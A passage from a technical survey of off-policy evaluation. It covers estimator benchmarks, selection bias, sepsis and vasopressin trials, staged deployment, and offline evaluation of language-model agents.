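where "top $k$" means the $k$ policies with the highest estimates. With $k=1$, it is the gap between the best policy and the chosen one.

In this invented example, two estimators score the same five policies by survival rate.

| Policy | True survival | Estimator X | Estimator Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 40% | 71% |
| B | 72% | 42% | 73% |
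| C | 75% | 45% | 81% |
| D | 78% | 48% | 77% |
| E | 80% | 50% | 79% |
| Average absolute error | | 30 points | 2 points |
| Rank correlation | | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Regret@1 | | 0 points | 5 points |

Estimator X underestimates every policy by the same 30 points, which leaves their order unchanged, so X still selects the best one. Estimator Y is much more accurate on average but selects the wrong policy because of a single large error.

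A good ranking is enough for choosing among candidate policies but not for deciding whether to replace current practice. Suppose hospital records show that clinicians achieve 76% survival. Estimator X puts all five policies far below that, although D and E are better than the clinicians. Estimator Y puts C five points above it, although C is slightly worse. Claiming that a learned sepsis policy beats clinicians therefore requires an accurate estimate of the policy's value.

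### Benchmarks in simulation

Voloshin, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, tested 33 methods on eight simulated problems, with horizons from 2 to 1,000 steps. They varied the amount of data, the randomness of the environment and the difference between the target policy and the policy that generated the data. They repeated each experiment ten times and found the target policy's true value by running it 10,000 times.

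No method was consistently best. MAGIC combined with fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) did best overall, coming within 10% of the best result in 30% of the experimental conditions. FQE alone did so in 23.7%, Liu and colleagues' state-occupancy method in 19%, and weighted per-decision importance sampling in 4.7%. Even the most reliable method was therefore clearly worse than the best one in most conditions, and an analyst who doesn't know the policy's true value has no direct way to tell when that has happened.

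Voloshin and colleagues also found that differences between policies can increase error more than a long horizon, which is commonly seen as the main cause. They started from a short problem with similar policies, then lengthened the horizon in one test and made the policies differ more in another. Both changes had the same effect on the largest possible trajectory weight, but the longer horizon made the estimates about ten times less accurate, while the greater difference between policies made them about 100 times less accurate. This supports Gottesman and colleagues' advice to evaluate policies that stay close to clinicians' practice.

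Doubly robust methods did much better than direct methods when the state left out relevant information, but often did worse when the environment was random or the behaviour policy had to be estimated. Intensive care has all three conditions, so the benchmark does not show which family is better for sepsis data. In the hardest task, a racing game with 1,000 steps, no direct method convincingly beat the average logged return, which ignores the target policy.

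Fu and colleagues' benchmark focuses on robot-like control tasks and provides 10 to 96 candidate policies for each. They got the true values from at least 1,000 runs per policy. Rank correlation between estimated and true values was 0.69 in the group of tasks where the logs covered a wide range of behaviour and the candidates had learned from those same logs. It was only 0.25 in the group where the logs came from sources such as human demonstrations and random exploration, and the candidates had learned separately.

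The best method also depended on the measure. In the group with less suitable logs, a version of FQE had the lowest absolute error and regret, but importance sampling and the doubly robust estimator ranked the policies better. In a set of maze tasks, no method estimated the values accurately, yet importance sampling consistently ranked the policies better than chance.

Fu and colleagues also looked at how the two strongest methods failed. When they did badly, the model-based method gave every policy a similar value, and FQE greatly overestimated poor policies. FQE's failure is worse for a hospital because it could lead it to approve a harmful policy, whereas similar values would give it no reason to switch.

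Both benchmarks are probably easier than evaluation on clinical records. Voloshin and colleagues ensured that the behaviour policy had some chance of taking any action the target policy could take, and they list confounding among the problems for future work.

### Live tests on websites and robots

Websites are the easiest place to compare an estimate with a real outcome. In an A/B test, a company can try a new recommendation policy on some of its users and compare their clicks with the offline estimate. Li, Chu and colleagues did this for Yahoo's front page in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (2011). They used logs in which the site had chosen articles at random, kept the visits where the new algorithm would have chosen the same article, and averaged the clicks. These estimates agreed well with live tests of the same algorithms.

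The conditions were nearly ideal for offline evaluation because each visit involved a single decision, random selection ruled out confounding, and data were plentiful. If a site picks among 20 articles at random, about one visit in 20 will match the new algorithm's choice. A million visits therefore provide about 50,000 matches, whereas a log of sepsis treatment may provide a few dozen.

Commercial systems are harder to evaluate when the existing policy is already personalised. In *Offline A/B Testing for Recommender Systems*, Gilotte, Calauzènes and colleagues (2018) compared several estimators with the results of past A/B tests on a large advertising platform. They found that the usual ways of limiting or normalising importance weights did not balance bias and variance well enough, and proposed a new estimator that models the bias. *Open Bandit Dataset and Pipeline* (2021) made this kind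 of check available to other researchers by releasing logs from different policies that ran on the same fashion website. Researchers can use one policy's log to estimate another's click rate, then compare the estimate with the known rate.

Recent work on recommendation often relies on simulated users. *Generative Policy Improvement from Observational Data* tests a method for policies that write text, partly on a public benchmark built from film ratings. A model fitted to real users' ratings supplies the rewards, so a policy's true value is known exactly, but only for the fitted model and not for real users. Another benchmark in the paper combines real articles with a reward structure that the researchers designed to be recoverable. This benchmark fairly tests whether a method works as intended, but not whether real users' preferences have such a structure.

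Randomised experiments can also provide the known result. *Offline Policy Evaluation as a decision support tool for designing Adaptive Experiments* measures regret against the experimental result in the LaLonde data, which come from a randomised job-training programme in the United States. Economists have long used these data to check whether methods for non-randomised records recover the effect found in the experiment.

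In robotics, some offline scores are meant only to rank policies. *Off-Policy Evaluation via Off-Policy Classification* (Irpan, Rao and colleagues, 2019) presents one for tasks that end in success or failure. The method treats the actions in successful runs as good and checks whether a policy's Q-function gives them higher values than it gives to logged actions in general. The score predicted which of several grasping policies trained in simulation would do better on a real robot, but it does not predict how often any of them will succeed.

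Predicting the success rate itself has proved harder, as the errors of the video models in DreamTrue showed. Live tests also involve delays that recorded images may not reveal. In *Physical AI*, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) explain that the robot and its surroundings keep moving while the software computes, so a well-chosen target can be out of date by the time the arm reaches it.

### Choosing the best of many policies

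Even an estimator that is right on average will tend to overstate the value of the policy it ranks first. Suppose an analyst scores 100 policies that all have the same true value, and the errors are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The largest of 100 standard normal values is about 2.51 on average, so the top score will be, on average, $5\times2.51\approx12.5$ points too high.

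Choosing the policy with the highest 95% lower confidence bound does not solve this problem. Each bound is $1.645\times5\approx8.2$ points below its estimate, so the highest bound will still be about 4.3 points above the true value on average.

| Policies scored | Average excess of the top score | Chance that the highest 95% lower bound exceeds the true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 5% |
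| 10 | 7.7 points | 40% |
| 100 | 12.5 points | 99.4% |
| 500 | 15.2 points | Almost 100% |

The analyst can restore the 95% guarantee by allowing each of the 100 bounds only a 0.05% chance of error. Each bound would then be about 16.5 points below its estimate, so a policy would need a very large advantage to pass.

The errors are rarely independent, because the policies share the same patients and often recommend the same treatment. An unusually healthy sample, for example, raises every score rather than favoring one policy. If the correlation between any two errors is 0.75, the excess for 100 policies falls by half, to about 6.3 points.

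Real candidates also differ in quality, so the one with the top score is usually better than average. If the true values have a standard deviation of 5 points, the same as the errors, the winner's estimated score will be about 17.7 points above the candidates' average, and about half of that lead will be real. If the true values have a standard deviation of only 2 points, the lead will be about 13.5 points, of which less than 2 will be real. A large lead may therefore be mostly error when the candidates are variations on one algorithm.

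The usual way to remove selection bias is to score the chosen policy again on data that played no part in learning or choosing it, so that the errors in the new score are independent of the choice. This leaves fewer patients' records for learning and choosing the policy. It also works only once, because if the analyst dislikes the result and tries the runner-up on the same test data, those data become part of the selection.

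Fresh data also can't correct an error that the estimator would repeat. If one of the 100 policies scores 20 points too high on any log, perhaps because only mildly ill patients received the treatments it recommends, it would get the highest score about nine times in ten, and the test data would appear to confirm its advantage. The more policies an analyst tries, the more likely that at least one benefits from such a flaw.

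### Model selection on a sepsis simulator

Tang and Wiens (2021), in *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested how well different estimators choose among sepsis policies. They trained 96 policies on 10,000 simulated patients by varying the size of the neural network, the learning rate and the length of training. They scored each policy on another 10,000 patients and calculated its true value from the simulator's probabilities. Survival counted as +1 and death as −1.

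| Estimator | Rank correlation with true values |
|---|---|
| FQE | 0.89 |
| Weighted importance sampling (WIS) | 0.74 |
| Fitted model | 0.66 |
| Weighted doubly robust, using FQE | 0.64 |
| The learning algorithm's own values | Below 0.3 |

The fitted model scored almost every policy close to zero, so it badly underestimated the good ones, but it ranked the set fairly well. WIS scores for good policies covered nearly the whole range from −1 to +1, though WIS generally separated policies with positive values from those with negative ones. Combining WIS and FQE in the doubly robust estimator gave a worse ranking than either method alone. The policy selected with this estimator sometimes had a value more than 0.5 below that of the best policy, and a gap of 0.5 is equivalent to 25 more deaths per 100 patients.

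For every estimator, the five highest-scoring policies nearly always included one that was about as good as the best. This is useful if clinicians can review a shortlist. FQE needs a new series of regressions for each policy, so Tang and Wiens suggest using WIS to cut the 96 candidates to 24 and FQE to choose among those. This two-step method worked at least as well as FQE on all 96, except with very small validation sets of around 500 patients.

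These correlations are probably higher than a hospital could expect. One sixth of the candidate policies had only a single round of training, which is too little to learn about outcomes more than one step ahead, so they should be easy to rank near the bottom. Well-trained policies would be harder to rank. The simulated clinicians also chose treatments at random in the main test, which gave good coverage and ruled out confounding. When the clinicians followed a nearly optimal policy, regret tended to be higher. Tang and Wiens acknowledge that their simulator has no missing or noisy measurements and that real records may give different results.

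### Trials of fluids and early vasopressors

The AI Clinician recommended less fluid and more frequent vasopressors than clinicians gave. Two large trials have tested a general shift in that direction, although neither used a learned policy.

CLOVERS enrolled 1,563 adults at 60 centres in the United States, according to Medical Xpress (2023). One group received restricted fluids and early vasopressors, and the other received more fluid, with vasopressors later if needed. Within 90 days, 14.0% of the restricted-fluid group and 14.9% of the other group had died before going home. The 95% interval for the difference ran from 4.4 percentage points fewer deaths in the restricted-fluid group to 2.6 points more. The trial planned to recruit 2,320 patients but stopped early, according to *Australasian Resuscitation In Sepsis Evaluation*, the protocol of the second trial. According to the review *Early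 Vasopressor Initiation Before Complete Fluid Resuscitation in Adults With Septic Shock*, all patients had received one to three litres of fluid before randomisation, so CLOVERS did not test withholding fluid from the start.

The second trial, ARISE FLUIDS, made a similar comparison in emergency departments. Peake, Macdonald and their fellow investigators (2026) published the results in June 2026. Patients in the two groups averaged the same number of days alive and out of hospital by day 90, with a difference of 0.0 days (95% interval −2.7 to 2.7), according to the abstract on McMaster PLUS. Early vasopressors with less fluid reduced pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs) from 5.0% to 0.6%. MRINZ, a New Zealand research institute, reported that survival at 90 days was also similar in its statement *Landmark Australasian study finds no survival benefit from earlier vasopressors*.

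These results make the AI Clinician's estimated benefit harder to believe. Its estimated value implied that better dosing could prevent at least three quarters of deaths, while CLOVERS makes it unlikely that a general change of strategy would prevent even a third. But a policy that adapts treatment to each patient could still help when neither strategy is better overall. Suppose half of patients have 10% mortality with early vasopressors and 20% with more fluid, and the other half have the reverse. Both arms of a trial would have 15% mortality, but a policy that always chose the better treatment for each patient would reduce it to 10%.

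Researchers could test such a policy on trial records if it chooses between the two strategies using what was known at randomisation. Each patient had a known 50% chance of receiving the recommended strategy, so there would be no confounding. In a trial the size of CLOVERS, about 780 patients would have received the strategy the policy recommended, and the standard error of its estimated mortality would be about 1.3 percentage points. Researchers could not use the same records to evaluate a policy that sets a new dose every four hours, because clinicians still chose those doses.

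### Trials of vasopressin

The OVISS rule concerns when to add vasopressin to norepinephrine, whereas earlier trials tested whether to use the drug at all. In VASST, published in 2008, 778 patients already on a vasopressor received either low-dose vasopressin or additional norepinephrine. Mortality at 28 days was 35.4% with vasopressin and 39.3% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among patients with less severe shock, the figures were 26.5% and 35.7%, which suggested that vasopressin might work better when started early.

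VANISH, published in 2016, compared vasopressin with norepinephrine in 409 patients within hours of the onset of shock. Mortality was 30.9% with vasopressin and 27.5% with norepinephrine, so the trial did not support that suggestion, though the 95% interval for the difference was wide (−5.4 to 12.3 points). Neither trial tested what norepinephrine dose should prompt adding vasopressin as a second drug.

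The VASSPR trial directly compared hospital recommendations to start vasopressin early or late. It included 3,959 adults with septic shock at 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho between February 2024 and July 2025, according to Europa Press' *Sepsis* (2026). Survival and recovery over 28 days did not differ significantly. Cardiogenic shock, in which the heart pumps too little blood, was slightly more common with the early strategy. Ithan Peltan, who led the trial, concluded that doctors can safely wait to see whether a patient gets worse.

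VASSPR is the closest randomised evidence on the OVISS rule, but it compared two general strategies and did not test the rule itself, which used several measurements of each patient. In practice, though, the rule was close to general advice to start vasopressin earlier. It advised the drug for 87% of external patients, usually starting at a lower norepinephrine dose than clinicians did. If that advice greatly improved survival, VASSPR should probably have shown some benefit.

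The size of the trial supports this. An odds ratio of 0.81 would reduce the 41% mortality in the external OVISS data to about 36%. If VASSPR had randomised individual patients and 30% of them died, the standard error of the difference between its groups would be about 1.5 points, so the trial would very likely detect a five-point benefit. But assigning recommendations to whole hospitals gives less precise results, and the groups' treatment differs less when doctors don't follow them. A smaller benefit, or one limited to certain patients, remains possible.

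*Real-World Adherence to Vasopressin Use in Septic Shock* (de Nadal, 2026), an observational study published a month after the VASSPR results, shows how much results can differ without randomisation. It covered 155 patients at a hospital whose protocol was to start vasopressin once norepinephrine reached 0.25 µg/kg/min. Mortality was 30.6% when doctors followed the protocol and 52.6% when they did not. After adjustment for recorded severity and other factors, the odds of death were still 2.27 times as high without adherence (95% interval 1.08 to 4.85).

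Much of the raw difference may have arisen because the patients treated according to the protocol were less sick. Judging from the reported figures, 63 of these 98 patients never received vasopressin because their norepinephrine dose stayed below the threshold, so they probably had milder shock. Of the 57 patients whose treatment departed from the protocol, 38 had reached the threshold. de Nadal adjusted for severity but warns that confounding may remain. The OVISS analysis also compared patients according to whether their treatment followed a rule, so it faces a similar risk of confounding, even though its sample was much larger and its adjustment more detailed.

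### Learned policies that reached real users

None of these sepsis trials used a learned policy, but a few studies in other fields have tested one on people. In *Offline Policy Evaluation Across Representations with Applications to Educational Games*, Mandel, Liu and colleagues (2014) used logged play to learn policies for choosing which concept a student should practise next. They compared the policies offline and gave the best ones to 2,000 students. The learned adaptive policy improved a measure of achievement by 32% and significantly outperformed both random choices and an expert-designed sequence.

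The offline evaluation therefore helped to select a policy that worked. The task suited offline evaluation better than intensive care does, because software made the logged choices and no teacher's unrecorded impression of a student could have influenced them. A poor choice would also only have reduced a student's interest in a game, so the researchers could risk checking whether their estimates were right.

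RL-DITR is a system trained on hospital records to adjust insulin doses for patients with type 2 diabetes. *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (2023) reports a trial in which 16 patients received its recommended doses and their average blood glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L. The trial shows that the system could be used on a ward, but not that it did better than doctors, because there was no control group and glucose often falls when hospital staff monitor and adjust insulin closely. The result also does not confirm an offline forecast. The main figure from the system's development was an average difference of 1.10 units between its insulin doses and the reference doses, which measures agreement with existing practice and does not predict a patient's glucose.

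## Using offline evidence to judge an agent before deployment

Most developers have to decide what to do with a policy before they can compare its offline estimate with real outcomes. How reliable the estimate must be depends on the decision. Dropping one of ten candidate policies takes much less evidence than changing how a hospital treats every septic patient.

### What an offline estimate can justify

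| Use | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Reject a policy | An upper limit below current practice, or recommendations that clinicians judge unsafe |
| Shortlist candidates | A roughly correct ranking, even if the values are wrong |
| Approve a small change | A low limit on the share of patients whose treatment would change |
| Start a limited trial | A plausible benefit, limited potential harm and a way to stop early |

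A hospital can reject a policy on fairly weak evidence, because if the rejection is a mistake, patients keep getting current care and the hospital misses only a possible improvement. It can also tolerate some errors when shortlisting policies, because only one policy on the list has to be good.

If a policy would rarely override clinicians, we can use the log to bound how much it could change survival, even if an unrecorded factor drove the clinicians' choices. Suppose the policy would override clinicians at least once for only 2% of patients. The other 98% would get the same treatment and have the same outcomes, so overall survival could rise or fall by at most 2 percentage points. This bound grows quickly when overrides are spread across patients. If the policy overrides 1% of decisions independently, about 12% of patients will have at least one override in 13 decisions. The disputed sepsis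 policies disagreed with clinicians at some point for nearly every patient, so their bound is close to 100 points, which is too wide to be useful.

A high point estimate alone does not justify replacing current practice. Suppose experience suggests that learned policies are on average no better than clinicians, and that their true advantages have a standard deviation of 2 points. An analyst estimates that a new policy is 10 points better, with a standard error of 6.5 points, as in the earlier example of weighted importance sampling (WIS) with 70% agreement. If both distributions are normal, the best guess of the true advantage is

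$$10\times\frac{2^2}{2^2+6.5^2}\approx0.9\text{ points},$$

and there is about a one in three chance that the policy is worse than the clinicians. Hidden confounding would add to that risk.

### Reviewing an evaluation report

In an invented report, developers use 4,000 stays to evaluate a policy for when to start vasopressors in sepsis. They estimate that 86% of patients would survive under the policy (95% interval 82.6% to 89.4%), compared with 80% under clinicians.

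Reviewers should check the decision times first, because every later check uses the same table of states and actions. They compare a sample of stays with the original charts to see whether each measurement in the state was available before the decision. If some readings came after the drug had started, the developers should rebuild the table and repeat the analysis before the review continues. The same applies if the table often leaves out the reading that prompted the treatment, as Frost and colleagues found with insulin. In this report, the charts and the table agree.

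The next check is whether the developers accurately estimated the probabilities of the logged actions. For the sickest patients, their model predicts that clinicians will wait 30% of the time, but clinicians actually waited 20% of the time. Each decision to wait therefore shrinks the patient's weight to two thirds of its correct value, and six of them shrink it to 9%, so the estimate would almost ignore very sick patients who went untreated for a day. An error like this should stop the review until the model is accurate at every level of severity. Here, a new model fixes the problem and the estimate stays at 86%.

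The report shows good coverage because the policy stays fairly close to practice. The effective sample size is 400, and no patient has more than 2% of the total weight. About 3% of the policy's cases have no logged counterpart. If none of those patients survived, overall survival would be 0.97 × 86% = 83.4%, still above the clinicians' 80%. If 7% of cases had no counterpart, survival could fall to about 80%, and the developers could no longer claim an advantage. An effective sample size of three would also end the review, even if the reported interval were narrow.

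The reviewers then compare estimators. Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) estimates survival at 84%, and the doubly robust estimator puts it at 86%. The process should stop if the estimates differ by as much as the claimed six-point advantage, or if any survival estimate exceeds 100%. Agreement is only mildly reassuring because all three methods use the same records.

The developers also test the evaluation on policies whose results are known or obvious. The estimates are 75% for a policy that starts the drug at random times, 71% for one that never starts it and 80.5% for one that imitates clinicians. The reviewers should have rejected the whole evaluation if the policy that never starts the drug had scored above current practice and still passed the coverage check. They should also have rejected it if the estimate for the imitation policy had missed the clinicians' 80% by six points, because an error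 that large could account for the claimed advantage.

The policy's estimated advantage disappears if an unrecorded variable can shift the odds of starting the drug by a factor of 1.3. Leaving out blood lactate, which is recorded, shifts those odds by a factor of up to 1.8, and clinicians say they also consider how a patient looks. An unrecorded variable could therefore quite plausibly shift the odds by 1.3, so the estimate cannot show that the policy saves lives. This should rule out adopting the policy directly, but not testing it in a trial, because randomisation would balance the unrecorded variable between the groups.

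Finally, the reviewers ask how the developers chose the policy. It scored highest of 40 policies on the same 4,000 stays, so its score is probably too high. The developers have kept a later set of stays untouched, and a single evaluation on those gives 83% (79.3% to 86.7%). The process should stop here if anyone has already used these stays to compare policies, or if the policy's advantage has disappeared. Here, half of the advantage remains, but the interval includes the clinicians' 80%. The hospital has a reasonable case for a limited trial, but not yet for changing its practice.

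### Between the logs and full use

In silent running, the software receives live data and records what it would recommend, but nobody treating the patient sees the output. This reveals faults that a cleaned-up log can hide, such as a laboratory result that arrives two hours after the decision. It also shows what the policy recommends for current patients, which matters because treatment standards can shift within a year, as Gottesman and colleagues warn. With 200 patients and 13 decisions each, clinicians could review 2,600 recommendations. If one in 1,000 is dangerous, they have a 93% chance of seeing at least one. Silent running does not show what would happen to patients if clinicians followed the advice.

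The hospital can next show the recommendations to clinicians and let them decide whether to follow the advice. This reveals whether they understand it, how often they follow it and whether it distracts them. Their reasons for refusing it are particularly useful because they may include factors missing from the old records. But comparing patients whose clinicians accepted the advice with those whose clinicians refused it would bring back confounding, since clinicians may refuse mostly for the sickest patients.

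A small randomised release removes that problem because chance decides which eligible patients the policy applies to. It measures the effect on outcomes, including any harm that nobody thought to look for. With 100 patients in each group and survival of around 80%, the standard error of the difference is more than five percentage points, so a release this small can detect a very large harm but not a modest benefit. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in survival from 80% to 84%, a trial would need about 2,900 patients.

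A randomised release also produces a better log, because the hospital knows the probability of each assignment. Software companies can release and log new versions often. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) describes how developers of conversational agents usually deploy a version for days or weeks, log its interactions, retrain it offline and deploy it again. If each version differs only slightly from the last, importance weights stay manageable.

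### Evaluating language-model agents from logs

A language-model agent writes text, some of which calls tools such as a search engine or a code editor, and reads the results. The state is everything the agent has read and written so far, and the action is its next piece of text. The software can record the exact probability of each token (word fragment) the agent chose. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole action, so the analyst does not need to estimate the behaviour policy. If the log also contains everything the agent read, no hidden factor can have influenced its choices. The operator also has to record the instructions and sampling settings, because they change the probabilities.

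The weights can have very high variance even when the action probabilities are known exactly. Suppose the old agent picks between two actions equally often and the new one picks one of them 66% of the time. Each step then multiplies the second moment of the weights by about 1.1. Over 50 steps, this grows to $1.1^{50}\approx117$, so 10,000 logged runs have an effective sample size of about 85.

Differences in wording can make this much worse. If each token multiplies the second moment by only 1.001, and the agent writes 200 tokens per step, the second moment after 50 steps is about 22,000. Many of those differences may have no effect on the outcome. An analyst could group texts that make the same tool call and compare the probabilities of the groups, if the wording does not affect later steps.

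A trajectory ratio is the probability of a logged trajectory under the new agent divided by its probability under the old one. In *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) found that these ratios spanned 16 to 30 orders of magnitude on four benchmarks, which included online shopping and household tasks in text form. They also note that analysts often cannot get the old agent's probabilities, because its developer has deleted the model or does not reveal them.

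Their alternative is a learned simulator. It turns each observation into a list of numbers and, after every action, generates the next observation by gradually removing noise from a random starting point. The agent under test uses that observation to choose its next action. In most tests, they created five policies by replacing different shares of an agent's actions, from none to all, with random ones, then compared the estimated ranking of the policies with real results.

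| Method | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Learned simulator | 0.82 |
| Weighted importance sampling | 0.48 |
| Fitted Q-evaluation | 0.10 |
| Doubly robust | −0.15 |
| Importance sampling | −0.61 |

Liu and colleagues attribute the positive results for WIS to ties between numbers too small for the computer to represent. The simulator's result is promising, but the test was easy because an agent can be expected to do worse as more of its actions become random. A harder test pooled ten policies from two trained agents and gave a correlation of 0.81, with a 95% interval from 0.23 to 1.00.

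The simulator's predicted success rates are also open to doubt, because it favours observations after which the tested agent would be likely to act as the log did. A real web page depends on the action taken, not on which agent took it. Favouring these observations improved the rankings but can distort the predicted success rates. Liu and colleagues tested only the rankings. They suggest using the simulator to rank agents offline, then spending a small budget on live tests of the best or closest ones.

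Good average results can hide harm to some users. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) used logs from a deployed health coach to compare policies for when to use tools. Heavy tool use had the highest average reward, but it did worse for users with low health literacy and high confidence in managing their own health. The sample was small and narrow, so the finding may not hold for other health coaches, but it is a reason to check results for subgroups.

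### When users choose the model

Recording an agent's probabilities does not help if users chose which agent to use. A reader who likes short summaries may choose a model known for them and also rate its output highly. Differences in average ratings would then partly reflect differences between the models' users. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) proposes combining the log with a small experiment that assigns models at random and with replays in which each candidate model answers stored prompts.

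The replays show what each model would write, and the experiment shows how users rate such outputs when they have not chosen the model. Jin and Syrgkanis prove that, under their assumptions, these two sources are enough to identify each model's value. The large log can help only by reducing the estimate's error.

One test of combining logged data with a randomised experiment used summaries of 48 news articles by 20 models, with both the log and the experiment constructed from a fixed set of rated summaries. With 20 randomised ratings, choosing models from the experiment alone gave a regret of 0.0170 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.0128 for the best method that also used 2,000 logged ratings. With 200 randomised ratings, the experiment alone did slightly better, at 0.0121 compared with 0.0128, so a modest experiment can be more useful than a much larger log.

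The proof covers only one answer to one prompt. In a longer conversation, users' hidden preferences affect what they write next, so replaying stored prompts no longer shows what would have happened with another model.

### Logs and sandbox tests

Developers can also run an agent in a sandbox, an isolated copy of its working environment. They observe the new agent's own actions, so they need no importance weights and avoid problems with coverage and confounding within the sandbox. With 400 independent runs and a success rate of 80%, the standard error is 2 percentage points.

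It is harder to tell whether the sandbox resembles real use. Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AgentBrew*, point out that real applications lack predefined tasks, automatic checks of success and faithful simulators. Suppose an agent completes 90% of clear requests and 40% of ambiguous ones. It will score 85% in a sandbox where one task in ten is ambiguous, but only 65% in real use if half the requests are ambiguous.

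Logs can correct for a sandbox whose mix of tasks differs from real use, because they record what users ask for. Developers can measure the agent's success on each kind of task in the sandbox and weight the results by how common that task is in the log. This does not reproduce how users react to a poor answer, or the harm done by an email that the agent sends to the wrong customer. Testing can also miss rare failures. After 400 runs without a serious error, the true rate could still be about 0.75%, or 750 serious errors in 100,000 tasks.

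### A language-model sepsis policy designed for evaluation

Some developers design policies so that others can evaluate them. A language model that gives treatment advice in free text has no convenient list of action probabilities. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* restricts the model's output to a vasopressor level and a fluid level, each from 0 to 4, which gives an exact probability for each of the 25 actions.

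The model learns to imitate clinicians and proposes eight treatments, which may repeat. A separate value model then picks the one with the highest estimated value, giving preference to treatments on which its two estimates roughly agree. Suppose the actions are ranked by this rule, and let $F(a)$ be the chance that a single proposal ranks no higher than action $a$, and $F^-(a)$ the chance that it ranks strictly lower. The probability that the policy chooses $a$ is

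$$\pi_e(a\mid s)=F(a)^8-F^-(a)^8.$$

If the best-ranked action has a 20% chance in each proposal, for example, the policy chooses it with probability $1-0.8^8=83\%$.

The doubly robust estimate was 0.881 for the policy and 0.667 for clinicians, on a scale where survival counts as 1 and death as −1, with later outcomes discounted slightly. The 95% interval for the difference was 0.091 to 0.300, and FQE also favoured the policy. But this result would fail several checks in the invented review. The effective sample size was 1.9 out of 500 patients, and one patient had two thirds of the weight. The study also had to cap 47% of the single-step probability ratios. If every patient survived a stay of average length, the value would be about 0.92, so 0.881 implies a mortality of roughly 2%, compared with 15.2% in the data.

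A comparison policy that chose treatments at random had a doubly robust value of −1.498, which is impossible on this scale, while FQE gave it 0.395. Another comparison policy, a numerical model trained to imitate clinicians, should have scored close to them, although the study made it favour their common choices a little more. Its doubly robust value was −0.481, an error of about 1.1, or five times the reported advantage. The study acknowledges the low effective sample size and says that exact probabilities do not make the evaluation precise.

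At a second hospital, the researchers mixed each policy with an estimate of the clinicians' policy, using enough of the latter to keep the effective sample size among validation patients above 10% at every step. This fixed the worst of the weight problem, but the advantage over clinicians fell to 0.058 (−0.043 to 0.172). The mixture that contained random treatment had the same estimated value as the clinicians. The mixed policies were probably too close to current practice to be told apart with data from 571 patients.

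### Training a policy to be predictable

Deshmukh, Schwarzer and Niekum (2025), in *Evaluation-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, make accurate evaluation part of the training objective. Their method looks for the policy that maximises

$$V(\pi)-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\left[\bigl(V_{\pi}(s)-\hat V_{\pi}(s)\bigr)^2\right],$$

where $V_\pi(s)$ is the true value from starting state $s$, $\hat V_\pi(s)$ is the evaluator's estimate, and $\beta$ sets how much evaluation errors matter. Suppose one policy has a value of 80 and a typical error of 10, and another has a value of 78 and an error of 2. With $\beta=0.01$ the first scores 79.0 and the second 78.0. With $\beta=0.05$ the scores are 75.0 and 77.8, so training would prefer the policy that is slightly worse but much more predictable.

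Deshmukh and colleagues prove that with a fixed evaluator, raising $\beta$ never increases the resulting policy's value or the error in estimating it. If a more predictable policy also had a higher value, training would already have produced it at the lower $\beta$. To reduce this trade-off, they train the evaluator together with the policy. The evaluator uses the policy's performance in a few short test episodes to predict its value in full episodes.

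In three simulated robot tasks, the new policies earned at least 99.9% of the usual reward. The evaluator's average error was lower than that of the best standard off-policy method, applied to ordinary policies, in two tasks (4.2 versus 5.3, and 13.9 versus 35.3) and slightly higher in the third (16.5 versus 15.8). The evaluator was also more accurate in a navigation task where the test episodes left out the real environment's obstacles.

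This approach needs more than logged data because the policy has to run in the full environment throughout training for the evaluator to learn from its true results. That is practical for a software agent in a sandbox, but not for a sepsis policy unless the hospital has a simulator it already trusts.

### Language-model predictions as added evidence

An analyst can ask a language model to predict the outcome of an action missing from the log. *APRIL* (Mandyam, Limaye and colleagues, 2025) did this for hospital patients who received potassium or concentrated saline. The researchers gave the model a patient's recent measurements and some medical guidance, and asked what the blood level would be after a different dose. They used a formula to convert the answer into a reward, then added it to the real data before fitting a regression.

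The method was tested by using one group of patients to estimate the average reward of another. When the groups were women and men, their treatment was so similar that the ordinary estimate was already accurate. When patients on low doses were used to estimate the reward for patients on high doses, adding the language models' predictions cut the error by up to 83% for potassium and 49% for sodium. The gains levelled off after about 700 predictions for potassium and 500 for sodium, when every dose was well represented. Combining two language models did no better than using the best single model, which differed between the two tasks.

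These predictions are assumptions about missing data. Mandyam and colleagues checked individual predictions only for doses that patients had actually received, so they could have missed errors specific to unusual doses. In the invented log, every severe patient got a vasopressor. If a language model predicted that 80% of them would survive without it, when only 50% would, the never-treat policy would again appear to save 87.5% of patients instead of 72.5%. A thousand such predictions would repeat the same mistake, and a confidence interval that counted each one as an observed patient would be far too narrow. The method is more credible for potassium, whose response to a dose is fairly predictable, than for survival in sepsis.

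### What released data must preserve

Outside researchers can check an evaluation only if the released data keep the necessary details. Yahoo's public news data, for example, reduced each user's 1,193 features to six. *What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Lee, Zou and Kosorok, 2026) proves which details matter for single decisions when the policies are known. A release can merge two kinds of history and still support the evaluation only if each relevant action has the same importance weight in both.

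In the original vasopressor log, untreated patients have a weight of 10 if severe and 1.11 if stable. A data release that doesn't distinguish severe from stable patients cannot identify the never-treat policy's value, however many patients it contains. If the release does record severity, it could leave out diabetes, even if diabetes affects survival, as long as clinicians were equally likely to treat diabetic and non-diabetic patients of the same severity.

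The amount of detail in a data release is a poor guide to whether it is adequate. Lee and colleagues illustrate this with the HeartSteps activity trial, using a rule that depends on whether someone took fewer than 150 steps in the last 40 minutes. When they grouped the minute-by-minute counts into five-minute blocks, they could no longer tell whether the person was below that threshold at 6.4% to 6.9% of decision points, depending on where the blocks began. With 30-minute blocks, the share was 33% to 51%. Adding back the 40-minute total resolved every case.

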